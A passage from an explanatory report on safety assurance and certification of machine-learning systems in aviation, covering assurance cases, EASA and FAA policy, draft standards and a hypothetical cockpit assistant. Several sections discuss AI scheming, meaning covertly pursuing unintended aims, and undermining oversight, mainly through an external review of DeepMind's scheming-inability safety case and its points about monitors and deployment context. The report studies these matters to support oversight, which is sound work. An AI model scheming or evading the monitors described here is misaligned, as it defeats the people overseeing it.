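Now suppose that the monitor blanks the display when the marked position is more than 200 metres from where satellite navigation and the airport database place the runway. At some airports, a taxiway runs parallel to the runway and less than 200 metres away. The monitor would accept that taxiway as the runway, and the tests didn't reveal this because all the deliberately wrong positions were at least half a kilometre off. If a tenth of the network's errors are nearby taxiways, the rate becomes

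10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/200) ≈ 10⁻⁴ per approach

which is about ten times the limit. This doubt defeats sub-claim 3, and the top claim with it.

The applicant could change the design by reducing the 200-metre tolerance, if satellite navigation is accurate enough, or narrow the approved use by excluding airports with taxiways close to the runway. Collecting another million test images would not help unless it led to a network that confused runways with taxiways less often.

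### AMLAS: the case for a trained network

Sub-claim 2 needs its own argument because it concerns a trained network. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such arguments, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, and developers return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem.

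| Stage | What the developers argue | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The network meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | The maximum rate of wrong positions per approach |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the network capture those requirements | An error limit in pixels that corresponds to metres on the ground |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Images from a comparable camera, including wet runways |
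| 4. Learning | The type of network and the training method are suitable | A log of the designs that the team tried and rejected |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on data that the developers never used | A separate team's tests on unfamiliar airports |
| 6. Deployment | The network still meets its requirements inside the aircraft | Flight tests with the real camera, display and monitor |

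*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The network must correctly detect a sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, and false detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, 1% is 18 false detections a minute. A car that braked for each of them would be dangerous, so other software has to combine the results from many frames before the car reacts, as in Pai's system for "No Entry" signs.

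In the second stage, the developers turn these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection. They also list conditions in which the network must reach that score, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every one that can occur. The example uses images from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones.

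A reviewer can ask about each of these decisions separately, for example whether artificial rain is similar enough to real rain for the network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a car's emergency brake for pedestrians and counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces. But AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers set the right requirements for the network. Paterson and colleagues also write that they focus mainly on traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models.

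### The BIG argument: one case for narrow and general models

The BIG argument, from the same university, fits AMLAS into a larger case. The letters stand for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues divide the case into four modules:

- The ethics module covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks.
- The system module covers hazards, monitors, human oversight and what happens when the system leaves its operating context.
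- The module for purpose-specific models uses AMLAS.
- The module for general-purpose models covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

Claims in one module have to connect with those in another. In one of the paper's examples, a model recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of the cases examined, compared with 3% for clinicians. Adding a penalty for such changes to the training objective reduced the figure to 8%. A reviewer can trace this argument from the danger to the patient to the penalty term in the training objective, and can see that the improved model still makes large changes more often than clinicians.

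In the module for a general-purpose model, the writer argues, for each dangerous capability, either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome with it or that controls reduce the risk enough. This module can support the module for a specific purpose. For example, if software supplies the crew assistant with passages from the approved manual, the evidence that this works would go in the purpose-specific module, and the model developer's tests for deception or help with cyberattacks would go in the general-purpose module.

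Habli and colleagues recommend against labelling capabilities such as undermining oversight "safe" or "unsafe". They say developers should instead show with high confidence that the model doesn't behave in these ways, and engineers should assess the safety risk once they know the use. The module for general-purpose models is the least developed of the four. Habli and colleagues say research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not yet had independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies on real systems.

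### The January 2026 method: thresholds and updates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, focuses more on how people write the cases. It reviews 112 studies and finds three common gaps. Many cases claim that a system is no worse than another without establishing how safe the other one is. Many lack criteria for judging whether their evidence is good enough, such as how recent or independent it must be. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release.

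The paper's templates therefore require the writer to state the threshold or comparison system, the standard for evidence, and the events that trigger a new review. For the crew assistant, such an event might be a new model from the supplier, a new manual or access to another tool. Stating these events is a practical addition to AMLAS and the BIG argument, because a supplier may change a language model without telling the airline.

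The method also separates limits that the surrounding system enforces from limits that depend on the model's behaviour. "The assistant cannot send commands to the autopilot" might mean the two are not connected, which an engineer can check in the wiring and the software. It might also mean the developer trained the model to refuse, in which case the applicant needs evidence about the model.

An assurance case can follow a template and still make a poor argument. One of the paper's example arguments is that a new language model is acceptable because it does at least as well as widely used chatbots on safety benchmarks. An airline that used this argument for a model in the cockpit would also have to show that those chatbots are safe there.

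### Whether the form stretches to a general-purpose model

Adler and Klaes describe a way to write an assurance case for a component whose final use is unknown. The supplier claims that the component has certain properties under stated assumptions, and the manufacturer of the whole system shows that those assumptions hold. For example, an infrared camera can detect a worker only if the worker's clothes let enough heat through. The supplier states this as an assumption, and the factory may have to restrict what workers wear.

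In principle, the developer of a language model could do the same, for example by claiming that the model returns the number of an existing page in 99.9% of cases, provided that the question is in English and the manual has fewer than 5,000 pages. Listing the assumptions is difficult, however. Engineers know from physics that clothing affects what an infrared camera detects, but they have no comparable theory of which changes in wording, documents or connected tools affect a language model's output.

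In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues, an outside team, reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose.

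The reviewers found that the case did not adequately describe the system. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or also the software that lets it act as an agent, its memory, its tools and its safeguards. The environment was equally unclear, because "internal deployment" might mean one research laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The case did not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who would oversee them.

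To continue their analysis, Barrett and colleagues wrote their own description of the system. It had eleven components, including the people who assign and review tasks, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the access controls and the monitors. DeepMind's tests had examined only one, the language model. A model that shows little awareness of its situation in a short test might get the information it lacked from prompts, stored memory and retrieved documents in a working system. The test result could therefore be correct and still not support a claim about the deployed system.

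This gap lies between evidence about a model and a conclusion about its use, and it appeared even though the claim was about what the model cannot do. The review suggests that any argument with a conclusion about harm has to include how the model is used. It does not show that arguments about what a model cannot do must fail, since a fuller description of the deployment might have closed the gap.

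### The Nimrod case and arguments written too late

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. The official inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

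Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, was a judge by the time he summarised its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He writes that the people who prepared the safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety".

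Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. But that record came partly from less demanding use. The Air Force had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s, and the fire followed refuelling in the air.

The Nimrod case was also an attempt to reconstruct an argument decades after the aircraft was designed. Haddon-Cave, citing safety engineers at York, calls this counterproductive, because engineers tend to search old documents for support when they should be looking for hazards that need work. The same objection applies to nearly every use of a general-purpose model, since the developer finishes training the model before the airline starts its case. The airline can reply that it has not yet designed the rest of the system, so the case can still influence what the crew assistant may display, which tools it can use and what pilots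 do when it fails. But if the airline makes those choices before writing the case, it repeats the Nimrod mistake.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in his speech. He said they should be short, involve the people who operate the equipment, and be called "risk cases" to remind authors that their job is to manage risks rather than assume safety.

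### Confirmation bias and measures of confidence

An author who starts with "the system is safe" and looks for support will probably find some. Haddon-Cave warns that GSN can encourage this, because its top goal is the desired conclusion, and that elaborate diagrams, some of them yards long, can give false comfort. Barrett and colleagues instead tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments against the main claim. In a counter-case for the runway detector, an author might start from "the display will lead a crew towards a taxiway" and look for the conditions that would make it true.

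It is also hard to say how confident an assessor should be in a finished case. If the runway detector's top claim needs all four sub-claims, and the assessor is 95% sure of each, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% doubts can add up. These percentages are judgements that nobody can check against a long record of similar cases.

Another approach is to ask how much a piece of evidence E favours a claim C, using the ratio

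P(E if C is true) ÷ P(E if C is false)

Suppose a good runway detector passes a test 99% of the time and a poor one passes 60% of the time. A good detector is then 1.65 times as likely to pass as a poor one, so an assessor who began with even odds should be only about 62% confident after a pass that the detector is good. If a good detector would still pass a harder test 99% of the time but a poor one would pass only 1% of the time, passing that test would justify 99% confidence. But applicants seldom know how often a poor detector would pass.

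Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of analysis but decided to publish verbal grades instead of numbers, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. DeepMind's tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. The two reviewers who did the analysis said that it made them examine the evidence more closely but that its outputs were not directly useful. That seems to describe most confidence measures at present, and to be a reason not to use them in failure-rate calculations.

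There is little evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan (2016) reports this criticism and the complaint that safety cases encourage a "tick-box" attitude. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that Leveson, one of the critics, gave too much weight to the Nimrod and too little to researchers who had found benefits, but conceded that rigorous evidence was lacking. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so the effect of a safety case is difficult to isolate. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, likewise accept that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. An applicant can therefore use a safety case to organise evidence, but shouldn't claim extra safety merely for having written one.

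### What independent reviewers can change

Outside reviewers can raise doubts about an assurance case that its authors missed. In its case, DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers even though nobody had hidden anything. The example weakens a premise on which the rest of the argument depended, though it doesn't show that Gemini was dangerous.

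Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They followed a detailed method, but many of the problems were already apparent when they first read the case separately. The review is therefore better evidence for having several experienced readers than for any particular method, especially since no other team reviewed the same case with a different method.

An independent assessor also needs access to the developer's evidence. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, gave both QinetiQ and the Ministry of Defence's project team the misleading impression that the work was complete, and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. DeepMind's reviewers had only limited contact with the company, so they couldn't tell whether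 the missing analyses existed. An assessor of the crew assistant would have a similar problem unless the airline's contract gave them access to the model supplier's test records and list of known failures.

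## How aviation certifies functions that use AI

Aviation regulators need similar access, because they approve a model only as part of an aircraft function. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) said it wants evidence that a system using AI performs its intended function "safely and reliably" within the operational domain that the applicant has declared. An applicant therefore has to state the task and its conditions before evidence about the model can count.

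The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask early on, including which decisions the system can influence, whether people can realistically do what it leaves to them when something goes wrong, and what it should not be used for. The runway detector has a short list of excluded uses (landing at night, in fog or on unpaved runways), but the applicant for an unrestricted crew assistant could keep adding to such a list indefinitely.

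### Levels of AI and levels of danger

EASA groups AI systems by how much they leave to people. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts recorded engine data |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The runway detector |
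| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | An assistant that enters a new route, which the pilots can cancel |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A delivery drone that decides whether its landing pad is clear |

The levels don't measure how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 display that marks a taxiway as the runway could contribute to a fatal crash, while a Level 3 drone over an empty field is unlikely to hurt anyone. Applicants therefore also classify failure conditions, as they would for any other equipment, and that classification determines the software level, from A to E.

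*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will initially accept an AI component only if no part of it is at Level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. Developers must also have trained the component on examples paired with the right answers (supervised learning) and finished the training before it enters service.

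EASA set the ceiling because operating experience and accepted methods are lacking. The ceiling is also roughly at the limit of practical testing, since a large fleet could collect the failure-free hours needed for a major failure condition but could hardly collect those needed for a hazardous one.

Developers cannot claim a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. An independent monitor might still reduce the effect of the network's errors. EASA is exploring monitors as a means of compliance (a method it accepts for showing that an applicant has met a rule).

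### Assurance of the learning

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side until they reach the code, and tests cover larger parts of the system up the right side until they cover all of it. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, making a W. It uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence from this added work. The evidence should show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component performs well enough, including on new or slightly altered inputs.

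For the runway detector, the developers would document every step from the original camera recordings to the finished network, so that an investigator could trace an odd result to a batch of mislabelled images, for example. They would also have to give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new images from its stated domain than on the images they already had. This limit would not apply to a snow-covered runway if the domain excludes snow. EASA's MLEAP research project looks for practical ways to establish such limits.

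The developers then freeze the network and convert it for the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than those used for training. The conversion might round the weights to fewer digits. EASA asks for evidence that the conversion has not made the network worse. If the manufacturer later replaces the onboard processor, it must work out which parts of the evidence need repeating, even though the network is the same.

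EASA also requires explanations for both engineers and pilots. A heat map can show engineers which parts of an image influenced the result most, and might reveal that a detector was finding one runway mainly from the car park beside it. Pilots need explanations they can understand quickly, such as a message that the display is blank because of glare. Where nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

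### The rules so far

Most of this is still guidance. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications that responds to part of the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems, and prepares for AI assistance (Level 1) and "AI-human teaming" (Level 2).

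The public could comment until March 2026. When Ryan reported on the proposal in September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The agency plans a second proposal that will apply the general specifications to individual domains. EASA lists the rules on aircrew, air traffic control, aerodromes and drone traffic among the regulations that this work affects. Different requirements could therefore apply to the same runway-detecting network in a cockpit, a control tower and a drone.

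The proposed third issue of the concept paper goes further than the NPA by extending the guidance to Level 3. EASA calls it the final concept paper under its current roadmap. Like the earlier issues, it is guidance and does not bind applicants by itself.

Applicants can seek certification before the rules are final because EASA can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with a feature that existing rules don't cover. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already using special conditions to apply its concept papers to certification projects.

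### When an AI tool needs qualification

Under EASA's principle of proportionality, the amount of evidence should match both the risk and how far people rely on the AI. This matters most for tools that manufacturers, maintenance companies and other approved organisations use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which means formal evidence that it does its job well enough. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

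Suppose an engineer uses a language model to draft software tests, and a colleague checks every test against its requirement. A bad draft wastes some time, but the colleague should catch it, so the model might not need qualification. It would need qualification if the manufacturer let it decide which requirements already have enough tests, because a wrong decision could leave a fault in the aircraft that nobody would be looking for.

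The verification has to be complete. If the model drafts 5,000 tests and gets 1% wrong, a colleague who checks one in ten will find only about five of the 50 bad tests, even without making a mistake. The check also has to be independent, which rules out using another copy of the model. Even then, experiments on automation bias suggest that a human reviewer will miss some errors, and EASA's paper does not specify how reliable the reviewer must be.

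This may be one reason Aviation Week's report on Airbus and Mistral AI includes documentation alongside pilot assistance. A technical writer can check a draft page against the engineering data before any pilot sees it. A crew assistant installed in the cockpit is aircraft equipment, so it also has to satisfy the rules for equipment.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA started with general guidance, whereas the FAA has mostly started with individual projects. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that existing aviation requirements should apply to AI except where they prove inadequate. Those requirements ensure that a system "performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard". The FAA expects them to be sufficient for networks that stay fixed in service, but the industry lacks an accepted way to show that a network meets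 them.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which developers finish training before it enters service, from "learning AI", which continues to change in operation. Engineers can assess a fixed version of a learned system, and they must assess each new version too. A learning system has no fixed version, so they would have to assure the learning itself. For example, a runway detector that adjusted its weights after each approach might become worse at recognising desert runways after a winter of use in Norway. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic and says they may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification.

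Another principle is to begin where the risk is low, so the FAA suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, and with functions whose failure has only minor effects. It says Level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control. On an airliner, losing control would normally be catastrophic and require Level A. The FAA might therefore accept a network in a small drone with far less evidence than for the same network in an airliner.

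The FAA also avoids describing AI as if it were a person. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and the designer remains responsible for what the AI does. EASA, by contrast, describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration between people and AI. The FAA is concerned that pilots who think of a system as a colleague will expect it to fail as a person would, when it may fail quite differently. Pilots could easily make that mistake with a crew assistant that replies in fluent, friendly sentences.

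The FAA and the applicant record their agreement on novel questions in an issue paper. The roadmap planned a draft policy for late 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose early any use of AI, including in preparing documents. It scheduled position papers, which generalise from several projects, for early 2026, and gave no date for the advisory circulars that would offer settled guidance. It estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

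*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report published in June, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, along with more research on real-time monitoring. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, so it is more useful as evidence of gaps in the methods that existed then than as a guide to current AI. It also assessed runtime assurance. A question about this approach in the 2024 roadmap was why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main system. The usual answer is that the backup is less useful. It can turn an aircraft away from a boundary, for example, but it cannot complete the flight.

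In another FAA report, Paul, Prince and colleagues build an assurance argument for an AI system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. They use a framework called the Overarching Properties, which replaces a long list of prescribed activities with three things to show. Applied to the runway detector, they would be roughly as follows:

- Intent: the written requirements describe what the crew actually needs from the display.
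- Correctness: the detector meets those requirements in the conditions it will encounter.
- Innocuity: anything the detector does beyond its requirements causes no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because reviewers can't identify unneeded weights the way they can identify unneeded code. The FAA calls it the largest challenge for AI and proposes collecting examples of unexpected behaviour so that designers can prepare for them.

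### The draft industry standard

European and US regulators would prefer to rely on one industry standard, as they do with DO-178C for software. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been developing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

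ARP6983 / ED-324 was still a draft in early December 2026. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026, according to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They were then working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot.

The draft described in that presentation applies to a "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which engineers assess as a single unit. This covers more than the models themselves but less than a complete aircraft function. For the runway detector, the unit would include the software that crops and brightens the camera image. For the crew assistant, it would presumably include the software that retrieves passages from the manual and assembles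 the prompt.

Engineers must begin with the usual hazard analysis, and they cannot use the standard if the resulting level is higher than C. The first edition covers only supervised learning on networks that stay fixed in service. It leaves out information security and human factors, for which the working group is preparing separate reports. Another report, on reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

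According to the presentation, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. "Correct" here means that the model meets its performance thresholds, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Pai's detector for "No Entry" signs could miss one image in ten and still be correct, because its requirement allows that. The presentation also calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds", which would confuse reliability with safety if engineers had not first derived the thresholds from the hazards in the aircraft.

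Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about whether the standard would be ready in time for its rulemaking, and the later delay suggests that the concern was reasonable. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates more on the development process than on the finished model, and it wants applicants to measure the finished system as well. Software levels have long raised the same problem, because a careful development process doesn't establish how often the resulting system fails.

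### Applications so far

The best-documented American case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. The company and the FAA chose the function partly because a failure would do little harm. The pilot makes the decision, and the software is classified as Level D, which is for software whose failure would have minor effects.

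Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the data and training methods, and test results. The two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper that recorded the agreement. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, no requirements were relaxed on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger system.

They take the project as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. That goes slightly too far, because an issue paper settles how a company may show compliance but does not approve a finished product. One of the three, Cofer, also works for Collins. The function also has an advantage over most AI functions, because developers can compare the network with the algorithm it replaces on as many inputs as they like.

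In Europe, several manufacturers had applied for certification, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun alerting as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection. An overrun system warns the crew when the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, proposals and research among the agency's recent work, but no approved product. This is only weak evidence that EASA had approved none, because a policy paper might easily omit an approval.

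Daedalean's landing system, which also served as an example in EASA's concept paper, is more similar to the runway detector. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes tests of the company's neural network as a landing aid for small aircraft, intended as a backup for satellite navigation and similar systems. In flight, the network identified runways from its training data as well as runways it had not been trained on. The project produced a report to inform future FAA policy, not an approval of the system.

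The FAA also mentions an example in which machine learning helped create a product that conventional software can run. Designers of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system used machine learning to develop weighted models of risk, whereas the older TCAS relied on scenarios that people had designed. Engineers can examine the resulting table of advice before flight in a way they can't examine a neural network's weights.

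All these functions are narrow, and pilots have other information or procedures to fall back on. Language models are only beginning to appear. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists them among the technologies that need guidance, but most of the concrete uses on the same slides are computer vision and optimisation. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition, helps crews organise information and compare options in the cockpit. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, but EASA warns in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

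### What the certificate covers

A certificate for the runway detector would cover one version of the network, running on specific equipment and doing a stated job in one type of aircraft. The FAA's roadmap requires an aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate to go through certification again before it can incorporate AI. A manufacturer with approval for one aircraft can reuse much of the evidence for another, but must examine anything that differs, such as the camera's height above the ground or the pilots' other instruments.

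Regulators approve some equipment separately from the aircraft. The FAA's technical standard orders set minimum performance for types of equipment such as radios and navigation units, and the Collins issue paper applies to several of them. A company can get approval to make such a unit without naming the aircraft, but installing it requires another approval. This is probably the closest aviation comes to certifying a component across uses, though the order still states what the equipment is for.

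The limits on use belong in the aircraft's approved flight manual, which pilots have to follow. These should be conditions a pilot can recognise, such as daylight and at least 5 km of visibility. A pilot can't judge whether an image has enough contrast for the network, so the software must enforce that limit. After the experience with Tesla's Autopilot, an applicant should also expect a regulator to ask why software doesn't enforce every limit it can measure.

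A new version of the model has to go back for approval. The manufacturer may not have to start again, but it must show which of the existing evidence still applies. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so developers who add snowy runways to the training data also have to repeat the tests on dry runways.

A new use requires the approval to be revisited even if the model hasn't changed. For example, an airline might want to use the runway detector to help pilots find the right taxiway after landing. The network already recognises taxiways well enough to reject them, but nobody has classified the consequences of sending an aircraft down the wrong one. The original tests also stopped once the aircraft was half a kilometre from the runway.

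The integrator, the company that combines the model with the rest of the system, has to obtain much of the evidence from the model's supplier. For a purpose-built network, the contract can require the training data, labels, test results and a record of each version. This evidence is harder to obtain for a general-purpose model, because its developer may consider the training data secret and may have discarded some records. EASA suggests that authorities decide in advance what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. An independent assessor could inspect confidential data without passing them to the airline, but this would not help if the supplier had not kept the records.

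### The crew assistant's application

The most restricted crew assistant starts with some advantages for certification. Its intended function is to find pages in the approved manual for one type of aircraft. It belongs to Level 1 because it helps people gather information. Pilots see only approved text.

Difficulties begin when engineers classify the assistant's failures, especially those in which it displays the procedure for a different fault. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near Kegworth. The crew, not automation, made that error, but an assistant that displayed the wrong shutdown procedure could contribute to a similar accident. If the applicant classes such a failure as hazardous or catastrophic, the assistant exceeds the limits of both EASA's initial policy and ED-324.

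The applicant could respond by removing emergency procedures from the assistant and leaving pilots to find them in the usual checklist. A wrong page about an airport's de-icing arrangements, for example, might then be a minor failure, which would put the software at Level D.

Another problem is that developers often improve language models' answers with reinforcement learning, which neither EASA's initial policy nor the first edition of ED-324 covers. The applicant could instead train a smaller network on pilots' questions, each labelled with the correct page of the manual. That would fit the rules much better, but it would produce a search tool for one manual rather than a general-purpose model.

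The FAA's proposed measurements show where the free-answering version has problems. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the agency has discussed with industry. The entries for the three products are illustrative.

| Characteristic | Runway detector | Assistant that finds pages | Assistant that answers freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: agreement with the expected output | Distance between marked and true runway corners | Whether it chose the correct page | Many wordings may be correct |
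| Behaviour inside and outside the domain | Marks runways by day, goes blank in fog | Shows a page or reports no match | May answer whatever the pilot asks |
| Expected error in use | Errors on new approaches | Errors on new questions from crews | Errors as judged by experts, who may disagree |
| Level of confidence in the output | Confidence in the marked position | Confidence in the chosen page | Confidence in each statement in the answer |
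| Sensitivity to small changes | Effect of slight blur | Effect of rewording the question | Same, but one word may rightly reverse the answer |
| Completeness of the data | Images from across the domain | Varied questions for every page | No list of the possible questions |

The page-finding assistant can meet most of these requirements in principle, although developers would still need a representative sample of pilots' questions. For free answers, the applicant can't define the expected output or show that the data are complete, so the application can't currently proceed. A better language model would make fewer errors, but the applicant would still lack an accepted way to show how rare errors are across the questions pilots might ask.

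Frequent updates could prevent an airline from relying on even the page finder. Suppose its crews ask 5,000 questions a day, and it wants a trial of 300,000 questions before it relies on a new version. Each trial takes 60 days, so if the supplier replaces the model every two months, every version will be out of date by the time its trial ends. The airline therefore needs a contract that lets it keep the same model and surrounding software for years, and preferably the same type of computer to run the model.

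An airline may find it easier to introduce a limited assistant as an application on the tablets that pilots already use for charts and manuals. Authorities let airlines approve many tablet applications as part of their operations, provided that a failure would have no more than a minor effect. This would suit an assistant for routine reference but not one that pilots consult about an engine fire, so the applicant still has to say what the assistant is for.

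### Objections from pilots and manufacturers

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says "black box" systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It adds that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control or understanding.

The second point is hard to dispute, and both regulators would probably agree with it. The first would exclude nearly every large neural network, including the runway detector, if regulators applied it strictly. EASA is less demanding because it allows other safety measures to make up for limited insight. In its roadmap, the FAA even anticipates an industry standard for validating some learned systems as black boxes. That seems defensible for a detector with an independent check on its output. The ECA's position is stronger for functions without such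 a check, since pilots who don't know why a system fails can't tell when to distrust it.

Manufacturers worry more about cost and delay. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a common process, companies will have to certify the same function twice, and the expense could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They give no cost figures, and their employers would benefit from a simpler process. But the risk of duplication is real. The FAA wants measurements of the finished model, while EASA has built its guidance around learning assurance, so an applicant may need both. Unnamed experts cited in Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* also worry that companies with limited resources will struggle to pay for compliance.

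The FAA and EASA have started to respond. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation. Bezzecchi and colleagues also recommend that the agencies run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings more widely under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU.

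Level 3 raises a different doubt, about whether enough constraints remain once the person is remote or absent. At Levels 1 and 2, pilots may catch errors that the engineers did not foresee, although experiments show that they miss many. At Level 3, the operating domain, the monitor and the backup must provide all of that protection. In its September paper, EASA asks applicants who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation, but does not answer the question itself. The FAA says that responsibility moves from the operator to the designer as automation takes over tasks.

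A Level 3 function can have a tight specification. A drone that decides only whether its landing pad is clear has a much narrower task than a Level 1 assistant that answers any question, and it can climb away if the result is uncertain. Doubts about Level 3 are more serious for a passenger aircraft without a pilot, where many failures would be catastrophic. The Level C ceiling in ED-324 and EASA's initial exclusion of Levels A and B rule out such functions for now. EASA plans to revisit its limits as methods improve, and a network that flies passengers without a pilot would then need a backup that can land the aircraft on its own.

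## Road vehicles, medical devices, industrial plant and the EU AI Act

Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, though pilotless airliners are still a distant prospect. Like aviation regulators, regulators of cars, medical devices and industrial plant have had to decide what they are approving, how applicants should state its limits, which changes need a new approval, and what to do about general-purpose AI. The European Union's AI Act applies across these fields and adds separate rules for general-purpose models.

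### Approving a car that drives itself

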